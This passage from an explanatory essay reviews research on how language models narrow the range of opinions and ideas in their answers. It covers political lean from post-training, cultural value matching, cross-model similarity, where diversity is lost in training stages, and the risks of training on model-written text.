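| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Feedback moved the model away from all three groups, but furthest from conservatives. Across all the questions, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

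A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has captured people's opinions. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four answers to a question. A model that gave each answer a probability of 25% would have W = 0.5 and score 0.83, while one that always gave the most popular answer would have W = 1 and score 0.67. So ada may score high partly because it spreads probability across the answers, and text-davinci-003 may score low partly because it concentrates probability on one. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 tended to express only a group's dominant view, for example by giving Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

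Later work confirms that the political lean comes mostly from post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families on questions from a large US election survey. All three base models scored near the political centre, while all three tuned versions scored near the average for strong Democrats. The base models scored near the centre more because they mixed conservative and liberal answers than because they held moderate positions. Their answers were at least as inconsistent as the median voter's. One would expect roughly this kind of mixture from training on text by people who disagree.

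Differences between countries are harder to test because a model's answer depends on how the prompt mentions the country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) avoided naming a country. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people, then compared the share of imagined people who favoured each position with real answers from the World Values Survey. In Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, better command of a language went with a closer match to its speakers' values. Across three successive OpenAI models, this held only in English. Commercial models may improve because of size or changes in training, so the OpenAI result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

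For *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as people from 19 cultures. The large Mistral model's answers were closer to real people's than the small one's (an average distance of 1.04, compared with 3.49), but the large Qwen model's were further away than the small one's (1.14, compared with 0.82). All the models matched Japanese people's answers poorly, with an average distance of 2.97.

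*SimBench* (2025) found a much steadier benefit from size. It measured how well models predict the distribution of people's answers in studies of human behaviour. For both base and tuned models, each doubling of the parameter count raised the score by about the same amount. This doesn't conflict with the finding that larger models repeat themselves, because a model can predict how opinions vary and still express only one of them when it isn't asked about the variation.

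### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models may not add much variety, because different models often give similar answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had each model answer every one 50 times. To score how similar two answers were, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

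DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for phone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined the comparison behind these figures. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and their similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how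 the researchers identified different ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original experiments. The excess is real, but much smaller than the first comparison suggested, and the revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference point is not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that the metaphors fell into two groups. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river metaphor, 3.3% used a weaving metaphor, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. These figures refute the two-group description but make the answers look even less diverse.

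Neither team had a good human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many of 1,000 people would do so if asked. Zhang and colleagues did compare models with people. Most leading models gave less varied answers than eight researchers at one university, who are probably more alike than the public. The sample is small, but this comparison is better evidence than the similarity scores that models are unusually uniform.

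### Pretraining or post-training?

A model's answers could be narrow because its training text was narrow, because pretraining failed to capture all of the text's variety, or because post-training removed some of it. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied the second possibility using base models whose training text is public. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of passages from that text, had it generate the next few, and compared these with the real continuations. They measured the effective number of different continuations, accounting for how much the openings varied.

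In the comparison with OLMo, the real text scored 339. OLMo scored 297 when it drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, and 219 when it always took the most likely token. With random draws, OLMo scored 12% below the real text, and two other model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, scored about 8% below it. Larger models did not close the gap. So even before post-training, a model slightly overproduces what is common in its data, as Goldberg suspected in 2021. The continuations were at most four tokens long, so the gap could be quite different over a whole essay.

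Post-training has a much larger effect. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.6. But the study grouped answers by the pairs of words they shared, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which a reliable model should give consistent answers.

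Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from each stage. They measured how far 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The developers first trained one version, Think, to imitate reasoning written by two other models. They trained another, Instruct, from that stage on examples from a wider range of sources. Both versions then learned from preferences between answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on checked answers. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

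| Version | Change after imitation | Change after preferences | Change after reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing came from training models to imitate other models and from training on preferences. Very little came from reinforcement learning on its own, which matters because reinforcement learning on checked answers has produced much of the recent progress in ability. But this result may not hold in other cases. On one set of school mathematics problems, the same kind of training reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, because nearly all its correct answers came to use the same method.

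Post-training reduces variety partly by removing wrong answers, which is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for 38% of the lost variety on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but another language model, acting as judge, preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one good story is better off with the tuned model, but a publisher that receives thousands of submissions written by that model may not be.

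The loss was worse on contested questions. After imitating its two teachers, Think had lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a test built around subjects on which people's values differ. The narrowing is easy to miss because the tuned models made the same point in different words, with a vocabulary as varied as before or more so.

Differences between cultures shrink similarly. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the World Values Survey and found that general post-training removed half of the spread between cultures but improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Learning from preferences restored a little of the spread.

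### Asking for other perspectives

Defenders of these systems can reply that a user can always ask for something other than the default output. Models can often give other answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports that models asked for answers one after another covered over 90% of the possible answers to simple questions. Coverage in this sense is good, and variety is lacking mostly in the models' first answers.

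General requests for originality work less well. Telling a model to give each user a novel answer barely helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models to write metaphors as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became considerably more varied on measures of meaning, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a company could add such instructions itself, so users would not have to.

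Asking for a particular group's view is harder, because the model has to get the view right. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats, representation improved only modestly, and no poorly represented group became well represented. Münker had models answer 36 moral questions as people from different countries. Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable across countries on 34 of the questions, although Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on all but two.

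Current models do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 cases from recent surveys in which a group's answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling error. The models gave the national figure for 14% to 20% of the groups. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time. Counting predictions of no difference as half right, they scored 79% to 83%, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics and 50% for guessing. These scores measure only whether the models got the direction of a group's average right, not whether they captured how much people within the group disagree.

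*SimBench* suggests one reason why that is difficult. Tuned models predicted people's answers better where most people agreed, while base models did better where opinion was divided. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) therefore recommends base models for writing in the voices of simulated people, and warns that even these need checking against real surveys, because a model may reduce a group to a caricature.

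Developers can also train a model on survey answers, but the result depends on what they reward. Suppose 60% of a country's people answer yes and 40% answer no. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right about a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One that answers "yes" and "no" in the correct proportions will be right only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours the model that erases the minority. This fits the results in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, where most kinds of training on the World Values Survey raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points but reduced the spread between cultures further.

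This outcome isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too uniform and others too varied, and that further training on examples could bring either kind closer to the variety of the target data. Unlike training on preferences, this method gives a rare answer due weight if it appears in the data. But it needs good data from the people concerned, so the problem of whose words developers collect remains.

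### Training on text that models wrote

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model's output could end up in the next model's training data and reinforce its biases. The loop can reduce diversity in two ways. The first is chance. If 1% of a model's output expresses some view and the next model learns from 100 samples of it, the view will be missing altogether with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

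Later models that learn only from such samples can't recover it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many views much rarer than one in a hundred.

The second way is exaggeration. Suppose 20% of human text takes one side of a question, and every model squares the odds in its training data, so that 20 to 80 becomes 400 to 6,400. The minority's share falls to 5.9% in the first model's output. If the next model trains only on that output, the share falls to 0.4%. If half of each training set is instead fresh human text, the minority's share of the training data settles at about 10.7% rather than approaching zero. Squaring the odds is an arbitrary choice, but the example shows why a steady supply of human text matters.

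Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on models' own output gradually removed the rarest material. Their own results show a milder form of this effect in ordinary practice, because developers now deliberately train on model-written text. Olmo 3's Think version lost 62% of its diversity after training on 2.3 million examples from just two models. When training continued on examples from several sources, also mostly models, the Instruct version regained a median of 40% of what Think had lost. The variety of sources seems to matter, as well as whether people wrote the examples.

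*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a related case for having many different models. This would help less if the models already resemble one another, as Jiang and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one cause may be models training on each other's output, though companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

So far, the loop has not made models steadily narrower in every respect. Wright and colleagues found that the range of claims in models' answers mostly grew between late 2022 and 2025, while model-written text was spreading across the web. But the best remedy they found relied partly on access to search results, and they warn that this benefit could disappear if models come to write most web pages. Human text is already becoming harder to identify. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people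 online as a baseline, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and excluded them.
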